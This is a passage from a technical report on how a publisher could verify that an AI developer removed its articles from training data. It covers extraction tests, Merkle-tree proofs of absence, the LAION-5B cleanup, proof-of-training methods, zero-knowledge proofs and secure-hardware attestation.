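
In an extraction test, the verifier tries to make the model reproduce the text itself. They give the model the opening of an article and compare its continuation with the original. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a New York Times article about Russian bounties on soldiers in Afghanistan. ChatGPT had memorised the article and, when given the opening words, reproduced the text that followed.

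A match is convincing if the model could plausibly have written many other things. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false positive rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. If the matching passage is 50 tokens long and the model had two equally plausible choices at each token, there would be 2⁵⁰ possible passages, or about a quadrillion. Even after 1,000 prompts, the probability of a match by luck would be about one in a trillion.

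The estimate is rough, because nobody can count the plausible continuations of a real sentence exactly. But it does explain why an extraction is stronger evidence when the passage is long and hard to guess and the prompts are short and few. Continuing "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" is no evidence of what a model was trained on, and neither is repeating a passage the verifier pasted into the prompt. The verifier should also switch off web search, because otherwise the system may look up the article.

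Extracting an article from a model after a deletion request disproves the claim that the model no longer repeats it. It also shows that the model still depends on the article's text, though perhaps through a copy on another site that the request did not list. It does not show whether the original files are still in storage. A judge without statistical training can understand this evidence by reading the model's output alongside the article.

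A failed extraction is much weaker evidence than a successful one, since the developer may have filtered the answers. A verifier with the model's weights can also measure how quickly the model relearns the removed material. *Compared to What?* found that models that had unlearned facts relearned them much faster than models that had never learned them.

### Which tests the publisher could use

The tests differ most in what someone has to do before training begins.

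| Test | Needed before training | Needed for the test | Claim of removal tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Nothing | The model's probabilities, matching unused texts and preferably a reference model | The model no longer depends on the data |
| Canary and rank test | A random string in the published data and a secret list of alternatives | The model's probabilities | The model no longer depends on the marked copies |
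| Watermark | Text written with a secret key | A large sample of the model's answers | The model no longer depends on the watermarked text |
| Backdoor | Samples with a secret pattern and changed labels | About 30 anonymous queries | The model no longer depends on the marked samples |
| Model seeding | Seeds in the samples and an extra training task | The model's reconstructions | The model no longer depends on the seeded samples |
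| Extraction | Nothing | Prompts and the original text | The model no longer repeats the data |

Xue and colleagues conclude from their survey that outsiders can usually test a model's behaviour with few resources, but that no such test formally guarantees the data is gone.

If the publisher planted no canaries in its 10,000 articles before the developer collected them, it can use only membership inference and extraction. It would do best to test the articles as a collection, and to try extraction first on those that other sites have copied most often. It can still put canaries in future articles to test models the developer trains later.

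## The case for committed datasets and training records that others can re-run

Testing a finished model means inferring from its behaviour what the developer trained it on. Other researchers would rather check the training itself. The developer could keep records of how it made the model, including whether it used the publisher's articles, and commit to them before it knows what a verifier will ask. Thudi and colleagues' objection that different datasets can produce the same parameters is another reason to check the training. If the parameters cannot show which data the developer used, a verifier has to examine the training procedure.

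The developer would publish a commitment to its list of training documents before each run and save a training record during it. After a deletion request, it would remove the 10,000 articles, commit to the shorter list, retrain, and hand over the record of the new run. The verifier would then check that the articles are missing from the new list and that training on this list produced the new model.

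### Proving that a document is absent

A developer can commit to a billion documents with a Merkle tree. The developer hashes every document, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, is left. Changing any document would change the root, so publishing the root fixes the whole list. To prove that a document is on the list, the developer supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the verifier uses them with the document's own hash to recompute the root. A tree over a billion documents has 30 levels, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. The proof therefore needs 30 hashes, which take up 960 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes.

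To prove absence, the developer must also sort the documents' hashes numerically before building the tree. A 2023 blog post on the method, *Why you should probably never sort your Merkle tree's leaves*, gives the example of a tree containing 2, 3, 6, 7, 9, 11, 13 and 14. To show that 8 is missing, the developer proves that 7 and 9 are both in the tree and next to each other, which leaves no room for 8. For one of the publisher's articles, the developer would produce the two hashes on either side of where the article's hash would be. The two paths take 1,920 bytes, so the proofs for all 10,000 articles total about 19 megabytes.

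The method fails if the developer sorts the tree wrongly. The developer could put 7 next to 9 and 8 at the far end, then produce a valid proof that 8 is absent. Buldas, Laud and Lipmaa (2002), in *Eliminating counterevidence with applications to accountable certificate management*, described this weakness in systems that certify which signature key belongs to which person. They were thinking of courts, where a judge cannot rely on a proof if its issuer could also have issued a valid proof of the opposite.

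Their remedy is to make the hash at every fork of the tree include the value that separates the left branch from the right. Anyone following a path can then see whether an item is where it belongs, and the developer cannot produce both proofs without breaking the hash function. For a dataset that rarely changes, an auditor could also rebuild the tree from the full list of hashes, which is only 32 gigabytes for a billion documents. A developer might resist handing over this list, because anyone with it can check whether a document they have is in the corpus.

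Each entry in the tree can also cover facts about the document. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the developer hashes every training example together with its source, its licence and a summary of how the developer processed it. An auditor could then look for everything that came from the publisher's website. But the publisher could not compute an article's combined hash to ask about it, because it does not know what the developer wrote in those fields. Buldas and colleagues split each entry into a key, which determines its place in the tree, and a body. To avoid the publisher's problem, the developer could use the hash of the text as the key and put the source and licence in the body.

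### Copies that an exact match misses

A proof of absence shows only that the dataset contains no file with a given hash. The publisher hashes the article in its own archive, but the developer's copy may include a menu from the web page or lack a photo caption. Changing even one character changes the hash, so the developer can honestly prove that the publisher's version is absent while its own version is still in the dataset. A dishonest developer could exploit this by adding a space to every article.

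Near-duplicate matching uses fingerprints that change only a little when the file changes a little. A fingerprint of this kind for pictures is called a perceptual hash. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), a study of how image and language models represent the world, used a common type. To compute it, a program turns the picture grey, shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels and measures the strength of 64 broad patterns of light and dark. It records a 1 for each value above the median and a 0 for the rest. Two pictures count as duplicates if their fingerprints differ in at most two of the 64 places.

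Exact matching can miss many near-duplicates. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of photographs for recognising data-centre hardware, still had 762,129 images after exact duplicates were removed. Grouping these by perceptual hash produced only 389,169 groups, the largest with 943 images. But loose matching can also group images that don't belong together. An earlier version of the grouping allowed chains of matches, so if A resembled B and B resembled C, all three went into one group. This put 76,558 product photos with white backgrounds together.

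Near-duplicates also make absence harder to prove. A 64-bit fingerprint has 2,080 others that differ from it by one or two bits. For each picture, the developer would have to prove that all 2,081 fingerprints are absent, and the proofs would take up about four megabytes.

For text, *TRAINING WITNESSES* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes hashing every run of a fixed number of tokens, starting a new run at each token. With 50-token runs, a 1,000-token article has 951 hashes. Changing one token changes at most 50 of them, so at least 901 still match, even if the article is embedded in a longer page. A paraphrase or translation would still escape detection. Someone must also choose the run length, because very short runs would match every article that quotes the same press release.

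### LAION-5B and Re-LAION-5B

Outsiders' lists of hashes have already guided one large removal from a public dataset. LAION-5B is a list of more than 5.85 billion links to web images, with their captions, which the non-profit LAION compiled from Common Crawl's archives. Developers trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of it. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023), a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported that LAION-5B included links to images of child sexual abuse. To find them, Thiel combined perceptual and exact hashes, searches for similar images and automatic classifiers. The search found 3,226 suspected cases, according to 404 Media, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them.

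LAION withdrew its datasets at once. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION (2023) stated that European data protection law required the immediate deletion of this material. The legal basis was the same right to erasure that individuals use.

Eight months later, LAION published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion links, and described the cleaning procedure (LAION, 2024). The Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection supplied 16.2 million hashes of known abuse images and of web addresses that led to them. Thiel supplied another 3,114. In 2023, LAION had computed hashes of the images in its dataset to protect it against tampering, so its staff could compare the lists without opening any images. They removed 2,236 links.

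Thiel's short list matched 1,714 entries, more than the 1,129 matched by the Canadian centre's 14 million hashes, though the two sets overlap. The short list probably matched more because Thiel had already searched this dataset with looser methods and then hashed the exact files. If so, near-duplicate matching found many of the files, and exact matching made removing them quick and safe.

People who had downloaded the old dataset could clean their own copies by comparing them with the new one. The comparison does not reveal which links led to abuse images, because LAION removed tens of millions of other links at the same time. At least one later image dataset built partly from LAION's, *MONET* (2026), kept only links that were also in the "safe" version of Re-LAION, and so removed 1.29 million images.

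The cleaning covered only material that the partner organisations knew about by July 2024. LAION also matched files exactly, so a resized copy would have stayed unless its own hash was on a list. Such copies are common on the web. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) cites an estimate of 700 million duplicate images in LAION-5B. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) points out that another public dataset, CommonPool, overlaps substantially with LAION-5B because both draw on the same source. Deleting a shared link from one dataset does not remove it from the other.

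Individuals without an organisation's support may also get a different response. When someone found their medical records in LAION-5B and asked for them to be removed, one of the dataset's creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

The publisher could adopt much of this procedure. It would supply hashes of its articles and of short runs of their text, and the developer would search for them. But outsiders could check LAION's dataset, as they can Common Crawl's archives. If the developer's corpus is private, the publisher would need proofs of absence or an auditor with access.

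Cleaning the dataset also did not change the models already trained on it. Thiel praised the new version but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The AI company Runway took down one of them, an older version of Stable Diffusion, around the time Re-LAION-5B came out.

### Proof-of-learning

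A committed dataset fixes the developer's claim about what data it used but does not prove that claim. In *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026) propose Merkle trees and chained logs for pricing training data, but acknowledge that their scheme protects the integrity of the records without proving that anyone carried out the training correctly. To verify that a model was trained on the committed dataset, someone has to repeat at least some of the training.

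Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed such a method, proof-of-learning, in 2021. They wanted to let a developer prove that a model was its own work, and reasoned that only whoever trained the model would have a full record of the process. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) would use the same method to check what data went into a model. It proposes a public trust that licenses training data to developers on condition that they use no other data. To enforce this, the trust would ask each developer for a series of saved model states, along with a list of the data used between one state and the next and any other information needed to continue training.

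1. It checks with a statistical test that the first state is random. Otherwise the developer could have started from a model that it had already trained on other data.
2. It picks some of the saved states.
3. From each of these, it trains the model on the listed data until it reaches the next saved state.
4. It compares its result with the developer's. If they differ by more than a set tolerance, it rejects the record.

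The tolerance is necessary because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips. Repeating every segment would take as much computation as the original training, so the trust has to choose which segments to repeat. Jia and colleagues suggested picking those in which the parameters changed most, but Chan and colleagues note that no known way of choosing has a formal guarantee.

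Proof-of-learning suits ownership disputes, where a thief wants to fake a training record for less than the cost of training. But a developer hiding data from a regulator has already paid for the training and may be willing to spend even more on a fake record.

### Proof-of-training-data

Choi and colleagues designed their method for this harder case. The developer gives the verifier its data, code, settings and saved model states. It must also derive the random choices in training from the dataset. To do so, it hashes every document, joins the hashes with a random number it chooses, and hashes the result to produce a seed. A public formula then uses the seed to generate the model's starting parameters and the order of the data.

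The seed makes it difficult to edit the list afterwards. Suppose the developer trained on the publisher's articles and later presents the same corpus without them. The shorter list would give a different seed, and therefore a completely different order. A document that the model saw at step 40,000 might now belong at step 7,000, and the saved states would not match the new order.

The verifier can detect the mismatch without repeating any training, because models temporarily memorize the data they were just trained on. Choi and colleagues measure this by subtracting the model's loss on the document in question from its average loss on documents that the developer held back from training. If the record is true, this score should jump between the model states saved before and after the segment in which the developer says it used the document.

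To check the order of the data, the verifier compares each sampled document's jump with the median jump for the whole dataset. If the stated order is false, each document has an even chance of being above the median. Suppose the verifier samples 100 documents and 70 are above it. With a false order, 70 or more would be above the median only about once in 25,000 tries, so the stated order is almost certainly right.

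Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a small language model, for 18,000 steps and saved its state every 1,000 steps. On average, the model's memorization of the data from each segment between saves was strongest immediately after training on it. They found the same pattern in versions of Pythia with 70 million, 410 million and one billion parameters. Pythia is a family of open models whose developers published the order of the training data. The effect was clearer in larger models, although it seemed weaker near the end of training.

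In one simulated attempt at cheating, the developer claimed to have trained on more data than it actually used. By sampling 1% of the data, the verifier could consistently tell honestly reported segments from ones where the developer had skipped as little as 5% of the data. The tests also exposed simple attempts to invent saved states.

A developer that secretly keeps a publisher's articles trains on more data than it declares. Choi and colleagues simulated this by adding undeclared data to one training segment, either 50% more web text or 5% more computer code. The memory test did not detect the addition, because the verifier tests only declared documents. But the parameters changed by an unusually large amount in that segment, and re-running it gave a visibly different result.

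With a 1% sample, the new tests require 1.3% as much computation as the original training. The verifier measures the loss on four samples, each containing 1% of the documents, and measuring the loss on a document takes about a third as much computation as training on it. The verifier needs additional computation and suitable hardware to re-run segments.

The publisher's articles make up only 0.001% of the corpus, far less than the additions in these experiments. Choi and colleagues consider it nearly certain that a practical check will miss a false dataset that differs from the real one in only a few items, and they write that their method "cannot yet detect copyright violations". The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because nobody can commit to that data in advance.

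The publisher has an advantage over the verifier in these experiments because it knows which documents to look for. With access to the saved states, its expert could measure the model's loss on the 10,000 articles at each state and look for sudden drops. This would be a form of membership inference that uses the model's own earlier states as reference models. It would probably work better than testing the finished model, because the articles' effect on the model can fade as training continues. But developers would have to hand over states that they treat as trade secrets.

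### How many steps to re-run

Suppose the developer says it has retrained without the publisher's articles, but secretly left them in. About 9,500 of the 100,000 training steps then include at least one of the articles. A randomly chosen step has a 0.905 probability of including none, so the probability that 50 random steps all include none is 0.905⁵⁰, or about 0.7%. A verifier who re-ran only 50 random steps would therefore have about a 99.3% chance of re-running at least one that used the articles.

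A single article affects just one training step, so a verifier who re-runs 50 of the 100,000 steps at random has a 0.05% chance of checking that step. The verifier would have to repeat nearly all of the training to be reasonably sure of checking it.

| Articles secretly kept | Steps affected | Chance that 50 re-run steps include one | Re-run steps needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 9,500 | 99.3% | About 30 |
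| 1,000 | About 1,000 | 39% | About 300 |
| 100 | About 100 | 5% | About 3,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.05% | 95,000 |

Re-running therefore suits publishers with large archives much better than a person who wants one page removed.

These figures assume that a false step always fails the re-run. In the example, a typical affected step contains one of the articles among 10,000 documents, and the verifier has to distinguish that article's effect from the small differences between chips. If the tolerance is too loose, the verifier could re-run a false step and accept it.

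The developer must also commit to its record before anyone chooses which steps to check, or it could alter just those steps to pass. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) builds this rule into a scheme for companies that pay a contractor to fine-tune a model. The contractor publishes a commitment to its saved states before a random draw decides which parts a committee will re-run. The contractor also puts down a deposit, which it loses if a check fails.

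Finally, the verifier needs the model's state just before each chosen step. If a model has 100 billion parameters of two bytes each, one saved state takes up 200 gigabytes, and saving all 100,000 would take 20 petabytes. A developer that saves every thousandth state needs far less storage, but the verifier has to repeat whole segments. Each segment of 1,000 steps would contain about 100 of the articles, so a single segment would almost certainly include some. Repeating it would take 1% of the computation used in training, 20 times as much as repeating 50 separate steps, and differences between chips could build up over the 1,000 steps.

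Su and colleagues found this compromise workable for fine-tuning. On Qwen3, an open language model, saving evidence every 2,000 steps instead of every step reduced storage by a factor of 1,996. None of the attacks they tried succeeded, and the scheme added 14.3% to the computation.

### Training Witnesses

In September 2026, Liu and Sharma published a system called Witnesses that avoids most of this storage. It checks steps during training, on the developer's own machines, and produces a certificate that outsiders can examine later.

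At every step, the software hashes the data and takes a fingerprint of the model before and after the update. To make a fingerprint, it multiplies each large table of parameters by a fixed set of vectors to get a smaller table, then hashes that table. Liu and Sharma prove that any change that leaves the fingerprint intact must affect many parameters. Spot checks of individual parameters are therefore likely to reveal such a change.

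After the software records a step, it uses the record to generate a random number that determines whether to repeat the step. In the main experiments, it repeated about 1% of steps. The developer cannot know in advance which steps will be repeated, so it cannot behave honestly only on those. Each entry in the certificate includes a hash of the previous entry, which prevents anyone from removing or replacing entries later.

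Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to two billion parameters. On the largest, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. It almost always detected data that had been added, removed or substituted in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to corrupt a model. In the same comparison, the method of Choi and colleagues did not reliably detect added data.

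In the publisher's case, repeating 1% of 100,000 steps means about 1,000 re-runs. This would be more than enough to catch a developer that kept all 10,000 articles, again assuming that false steps fail when re-run. A developer that kept only one article would still have a 99% chance of going undetected.

The publisher faces a more serious obstacle. A data owner who asks for removal needs to know that their data was left out, but Liu and Sharma say their system protects against false claims of exclusion only where the training data is open. They do not explain why. Presumably a developer could disguise the articles, for instance by encoding the text differently, so that the hashes would not match. Someone who could read the data would notice, but for a commercial model with a private corpus, that person would have to be a regulator or an auditor.

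The certificate also depends on a small program that runs on the developer's computers and signs the entries. Liu and Sharma scramble its code and assume that the developer can't forge its output, extract its secrets or modify it unnoticed. These are strong assumptions about a company with skilled engineers and full control of the machines. In principle, a cryptographic proof could replace the scrambled program, but it would be slower.

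They also assume that the verifier issues a single-use number for each run and counts an abandoned run as a failure. Otherwise, a developer with one false step could abandon each run in which the software happened to check that step, start again, and publish only a run in which the software didn't check it.

### Linking the record to the model in use

A developer could present a flawless training record for one model and sell access to another. Chan and colleagues describe a developer that trains a model on approved data, passes the check, and then secretly trains it further on material of its own.

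They suggest that if the developer rents its computers from a cloud company, the verifier give that company a hash of the approved model's parameters. The cloud company would refuse to run any model with a different hash. If the developer owns its hardware, a verifier with a copy of the approved model could send unusual questions to both that copy and the model the developer is running, then compare the probabilities the two assign to their answers. Developers sometimes add noise or watermarks to their models' output, so the verifier would have to know about these and allow for them.

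Both checks require the developer to let someone else examine the final parameters. If it refuses, Chan and colleagues think a verifier could do little to establish that the model the public uses is the one in the record.

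## The case for proofs that keep data and models secret

To re-run a training record, a verifier needs the data and the saved model states, which developers are reluctant to hand over. An independent auditor could look at them in confidence, but in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) doubt that this will often work. The auditor would need rare expertise and very good security, and in many cases nobody has the trust of both the developer and the people questioning it.

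Supporters of secret-preserving proofs therefore want the developer to supply evidence that its new model was trained on a dataset that excludes the publisher's articles. The developer would not have to open its archives, and the evidence would reveal nothing else. It could be a zero-knowledge proof, which relies on mathematics, or an attestation from secure hardware.

### How to prove a computation

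To make a zero-knowledge proof of training, the developer first rewrites the training as a long list of equations between whole numbers. For example, to prove that 17 divided by 5 is 3, rounded down, the developer supplies the remainder, 2. The proof then shows that 17 = 3 × 5 + 2 and that the remainder is between 0 and 4. For harder functions, such as exponentials, the developer proves that each pair of input and output appears in a public table.

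A SNARK is a short proof that lets a verifier check the enormous number of equations produced by training a model without going through them one by one. The developer's software encodes the equations as polynomials and commits to these, then tests the polynomial at one random point out of about 2²⁵⁵. If any value is wrong, the developer's polynomial will differ from the correct one, and two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at *d* points at most. Even if the degree is a billion, a false polynomial has less than a one in 10⁶⁷ chance of passing. The software also adds random numbers to hide the values.

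### A protocol for provable unlearning

*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) presents a protocol for deletion requests that uses SNARKs. The protocol covers the model's whole history because simpler schemes leave gaps. If a developer proves only that it ran an unlearning program, it could have lied about the original training. If it also proves how it did the original training, it could still delete an item in one round and add it back in the next.

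The developer and the users first agree on three programs, which create the initial model, train it, and unlearn data. The protocol then has four parts.

1. Commit to the dataset. The developer publishes hashes of the model, of a list of training items, of a list of deleted items, and of any stored information that the unlearning program needs. Both lists start empty.
2. Prove training. When the developer adds data, it runs the training program and publishes new hashes. It proves that it ran the program correctly on the listed data, and that none of the training items is on the deleted list.
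3. Update after a request. The developer moves the item's hash from the training list to the deleted list and runs the unlearning program. It proves that it did this correctly, that the two lists still have nothing in common, and that everything already on the deleted list is still there.
4. Prove that the item is absent. The developer shows the user that the item is on the deleted list. Nothing can be on both lists, so the item is not on the training list.

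This way of proving absence does not require a sorted Merkle tree, and making or checking the last proof takes less than a second. But someone has to keep checking the developer's later proofs, which stop it from adding the item back. Users could share this work or leave it to an auditor they trust. Eisenhofer and colleagues prove that a developer cannot restore a deleted item undetected without breaking the hash function or the proof system.

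The guarantee covers only the listed entry, which is a hash of the item together with an identifier for the user who supplied it. If the developer also collected one of the publisher's articles from another website, that copy has a different entry and can stay on the training list while all the proofs remain valid.

The proofs also cannot make a weak unlearning method stronger. If the developer and the users agree on a program that subtracts the updates the unwanted data caused, the developer can prove that it ran the program correctly, but the result is still only approximate unlearning. They would have to agree on retraining instead to support the claim that the model no longer depends on the data.

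Eisenhofer and colleagues ran their tests on tiny models: linear regression, logistic regression and neural networks with two or four hidden neurons. They trained each model on 100 artificial examples of ten numbers each. For linear regression, the proof of training took four and a half minutes to make and about a minute and a half to check.

They then had the linear model unlearn ten examples. Proving this took almost five minutes with retraining and a little over two minutes when they subtracted the recorded updates. It took 53 seconds with a third method, which trains the model to do worse on the unwanted examples. The approximate methods were faster to prove, but they support a weaker claim. For the network with four hidden neurons, which has about 50 parameters, the proof of training took 24 minutes.

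### Proving training first and answering questions later

The protocol of Eisenhofer and colleagues shows only whether a particular item is on the training list. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' system, ZkAudit, lets outsiders ask questions that nobody had thought of at the time of training.

In the first stage, the developer commits to its dataset and uses a public source of random numbers to set the order of the data. It then trains a randomly initialized model or a public one, and proves that it carried out every training step correctly. Finally, it publishes a commitment to the finished weights.

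The second stage can come months later. An outsider writes a question as a program that takes the dataset and the weights as inputs. The developer runs the program in private, then publishes the answer with a proof that the program used the committed data and weights. The developer does not have to prove the training again for each new question.

This flexibility would help the publisher check for near-duplicates. The publisher could ask how many documents in the corpus share a run of 50 tokens with any of its articles. A count of zero would show that no document in the committed corpus contained a passage that long copied verbatim from its articles, whatever menus or captions surrounded it, without revealing anything else about the corpus.

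Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested a copyright question of this type on 1,020 pictures of flowers. Their program computed a numerical description of each picture and checked that it was not too similar to the description of a copyright holder's picture. The audit cost $108, or about ten cents per picture, apparently excluding the proof of training. At that price, auditing a billion documents would cost about $100 million. Searching for runs of text should be much cheaper than analysing pictures with a neural network, but they did not test text.

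Producing the proof of training takes the most computation. For MobileNet v2, an image model with 3.5 million parameters, proving one training step on a single picture took between 48 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision. Checking the proof took a hundredth of a second. At the highest precision, the models' accuracy was within 0.7 percentage points of that of models trained the ordinary way.

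ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), which developers may also want to keep secret. A developer can refuse to answer a question, and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues expect it to refuse if the answer would expose the training data. A court or a contract would have to specify which questions the developer must answer.

### Masking the removed data

In *zkUnlearner*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), who are not the group that designed model seeding, object that using a list of deleted items is cumbersome because the lists and equations change with every request. They also object that the public can see how many items the developer has deleted. They instead leave the committed dataset unchanged and add a secret mask with one bit per item, which is 1 if the developer keeps the item and 0 if it removes it.

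The developer then retrains from scratch with the mask built into the calculation. In linear regression, for example, each training step adjusts the weight for feature *j* in proportion to this gradient:

gradient = (1/*N*) × [*b*₁*x*₁ⱼ*e*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ⱼ*e*₂ + …]

Here *b*ᵢ is the bit for item *i*, *x*ᵢⱼ is the item's value for the feature, *e*ᵢ is the model's error on the item, and *N* is the number of items kept. An item whose bit is 0 contributes nothing. After each new request, the developer combines the old mask with the new one so that a bit is 1 only if it is 1 in both. The developer therefore cannot bring back a removed item.

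A larger mask can cover parts of an item, so someone could have their face removed from a set of photographs while the developer keeps the backgrounds. Wang and colleagues also propose defences against developers that fake their training updates.

The mask adds very little work. In the tests, which again used very small models, it increased the number of equations by 0.17% to 1.6%. For a network with four inputs, four hidden neurons and four outputs, proving one training step on 50 examples took 0.94 seconds.

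Masking has a drawback for anyone who also wants the files deleted. The developer keeps making its proofs from the original dataset, so it seems it would have to keep the publisher's articles to prove that it no longer trains on them. With the deleted list, it needs to keep only the articles' hashes.

Both protocols also assume that data owners supply their data to the developer directly. Under *zkUnlearner*, each owner checks and signs the commitment to its own mask. A publisher whose articles the developer collected from the web has no such commitment to sign, and would first have to establish which items in the corpus are its own.

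### The cost of proofs for larger models

Kaizen, a system from 2024, proves full training iterations for deeper neural networks. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen takes 882 seconds, about 15 minutes, per iteration on VGG-11, an image model with ten million parameters. At that speed, proving the 100,000 training steps in the publisher's example one after another would take 2.8 years. A model with 100 billion parameters is 10,000 times larger than VGG-11.

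*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains why proofs are so slow. AI chips are built for numbers of 8 or 16 bits, while many proof systems calculate with numbers of about 256 bits. The developer must also account for every intermediate result, and these results take up far more space than the model. Proving one fine-tuning step for a model with seven billion parameters uses about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and the work fits on a single chip only because the software handles one layer at a time.

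Fine-tuning is additional training that adapts an existing model, and proving it can take much less computation. A common method called LoRA freezes the original parameters and trains a small adapter beside them. For a layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 table of parameters, an adapter with a rank, or width, of eight consists of two narrow tables, one with eight rows and the other with eight columns. Together they have 65,536 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the original table.

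*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports that proving one training step took an average of 16.8 seconds on a server with two to four GPUs, using adapters of rank 8 and texts of 2,048 tokens. At that rate, a fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps would take about two days to prove. Doubling the rank raised the time per step to 31.2 seconds. After proving the steps, the software merges their proofs into one of about four megabytes, which a laptop can check in less than a fifth of a second. The approximations in the proof raised the model's perplexity, a measure of its error in predicting text, by 2.2%.

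These figures are hard to apply to other models, because Xia and colleagues list the size of the underlying model as not reported. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers the same kind of fine-tuning on models of known size. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step took between 122 and 249 seconds on one GPU, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. When Xia and colleagues ran VeriLoRA on a 13-billion-parameter model with long texts, proving a step took 327 seconds and needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte GPU has.

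A proof of fine-tuning starts from a model that already exists. If the developer trained that model on the publisher's articles, it can truthfully prove that none of them were in the fine-tuning data, even though the finished model may still depend on them. Such a proof would be more useful to, for example, a hospital that had supplied patient records only for fine-tuning and now wanted them removed.

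Proving a full retraining run at VeriLoRA's ratio would be prohibitively expensive. If retraining without the articles costs $50 million, a proof that takes 1,000 times as much computation would cost $50 billion.

The developer could prove a random sample of steps instead. It would commit to its record of the run, the verifier would pick 50 of the 100,000 steps, and the developer would prove only those. The developer could not make a valid proof for a step that used an undeclared article, so the chance of catching a violation would be the same as with re-running. Proving 50 steps would take as much computation as training for 50,000, so the cost would fall to about $25 million, still half that of the retraining.

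### Proving how a model performs

zkLLMPoT, a system Liang and colleagues published in October 2026, avoids the computation needed to prove training by proving only how well a finished model predicts a text.

The developer first commits to the model's weights, so it cannot adjust the model to suit the texts the auditor then chooses. The developer runs the model on those texts and proves the model's loss on them without revealing the weights. The amount of computation the proof requires does not depend on how long the training took.

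Liang and colleagues estimate that making the proof for a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens would take 131 seconds on one GPU. They did not time a complete proof at this size. They added up times for the model's main operations, some measured separately with artificial inputs and others estimated from measurements at other sizes. Committing to the weights takes roughly another half hour, but the developer has to do this only once per model.

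| System | What the developer proves | Model | Time to make the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenhofer and colleagues | Training on 100 examples | Linear regression | 4.5 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| ZkAudit | One training step on one picture | 3.5 million parameters | 48 to 328 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| Kaizen | One training iteration | 10 million parameters | 882 seconds | 0.13 seconds |
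| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One fine-tuning step, rank 8 | Size not reported | 16.8 seconds | 0.008 seconds |
| *VeriLoRA* | One fine-tuning step | 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds | 14% to 31% of the proving time |
| zkLLMPoT | Loss on 512 tokens | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds, partly estimated | Under 0.5 seconds |

The times come from different machines and tasks, so they give only a rough idea of scale. The low figure for zkLLMPoT reflects an easier task, since its proof covers one pass through the finished model and leaves out the training data. The proof therefore cannot show which data trained the model, and Liang and colleagues warn against treating it as evidence of where a model came from.

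The publisher could still use membership inference if the developer refuses to release the model's probabilities, which the method requires. The developer could instead prove the model's loss on each text. In experiments by Banaei and colleagues, 87 matched pairs of documents were enough if the verifier also had an earlier saved state of the model for comparison. Measuring the loss of both models on all 174 documents would take 348 proofs, or just under 13 hours on one GPU at 131 seconds per proof. A larger model might need a different number of pairs.

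Committing to the model first works only if the developer cannot guess the auditor's texts. The publisher has already sent the developer a list of its 10,000 articles, so a cheating developer could train the model to predict them badly before committing to it. As with canaries, the publisher should also treat very high losses as suspicious.

### Attestation by secure hardware

A secure processor can run a program in a protected area of memory that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. A developer could use one to produce an attestation of its retraining.

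1. The processor loads the training program into protected memory and hashes it. Engineers call this hash the program's measurement.
2. The program hashes the dataset as it reads it, trains the model, and hashes the finished weights.
3. The processor signs the measurement and the other hashes with a secret key that only the chip can use.
4. The verifier checks the signature against a certificate from the chip's maker. It compares the measurement with the hash of a training program that it has reviewed, and the dataset's hash with the developer's published commitment.

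If everything matches, the publisher knows which committed dataset produced the model. The developer can then use the dataset's Merkle tree to prove that the articles are absent.

Eisenhofer and colleagues note that a secure processor could replace the SNARK in their protocol. The lists and hashes would stay the same, but users would check a signature instead of a mathematical proof. They also describe an earlier system by Weng and others that runs SISA, the sharded form of retraining, inside Intel's SGX secure processors.

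Attestation should add far less computation than a proof, because the chip performs the training directly and does not have to turn it into equations. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* provides only partial evidence for this. It found that running the software that selects the data and records the training inside a secure processor added 3% to 6% to the time. The model's intermediate results stayed outside the processor, so the added time could be quite different if a whole language model were trained in protected memory.

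Eisenhofer and colleagues are also concerned that secure processors may have too little protected memory, may not cover the GPUs that do most of the computation, and may leak secrets through side effects such as timing. Nvidia has since added a secure mode to some of its data-centre GPUs, which at least partly addresses the GPU problem.

Researchers have also broken the protections of some secure processors through physical attacks. Such attacks are a greater concern here than in most uses of the technology, because a developer that owns its data centre has unlimited physical access to the chips used to check its claims. A verifier would have more reason to trust an attestation from a machine the developer rents from a cloud company, provided the company has no interest in helping the developer cheat.

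### What a verifier would have to trust

A verifier who accepts a cryptographic proof has to trust the mathematics behind it, but not the developer's machines or any chip maker. Other people can check the same proof themselves.

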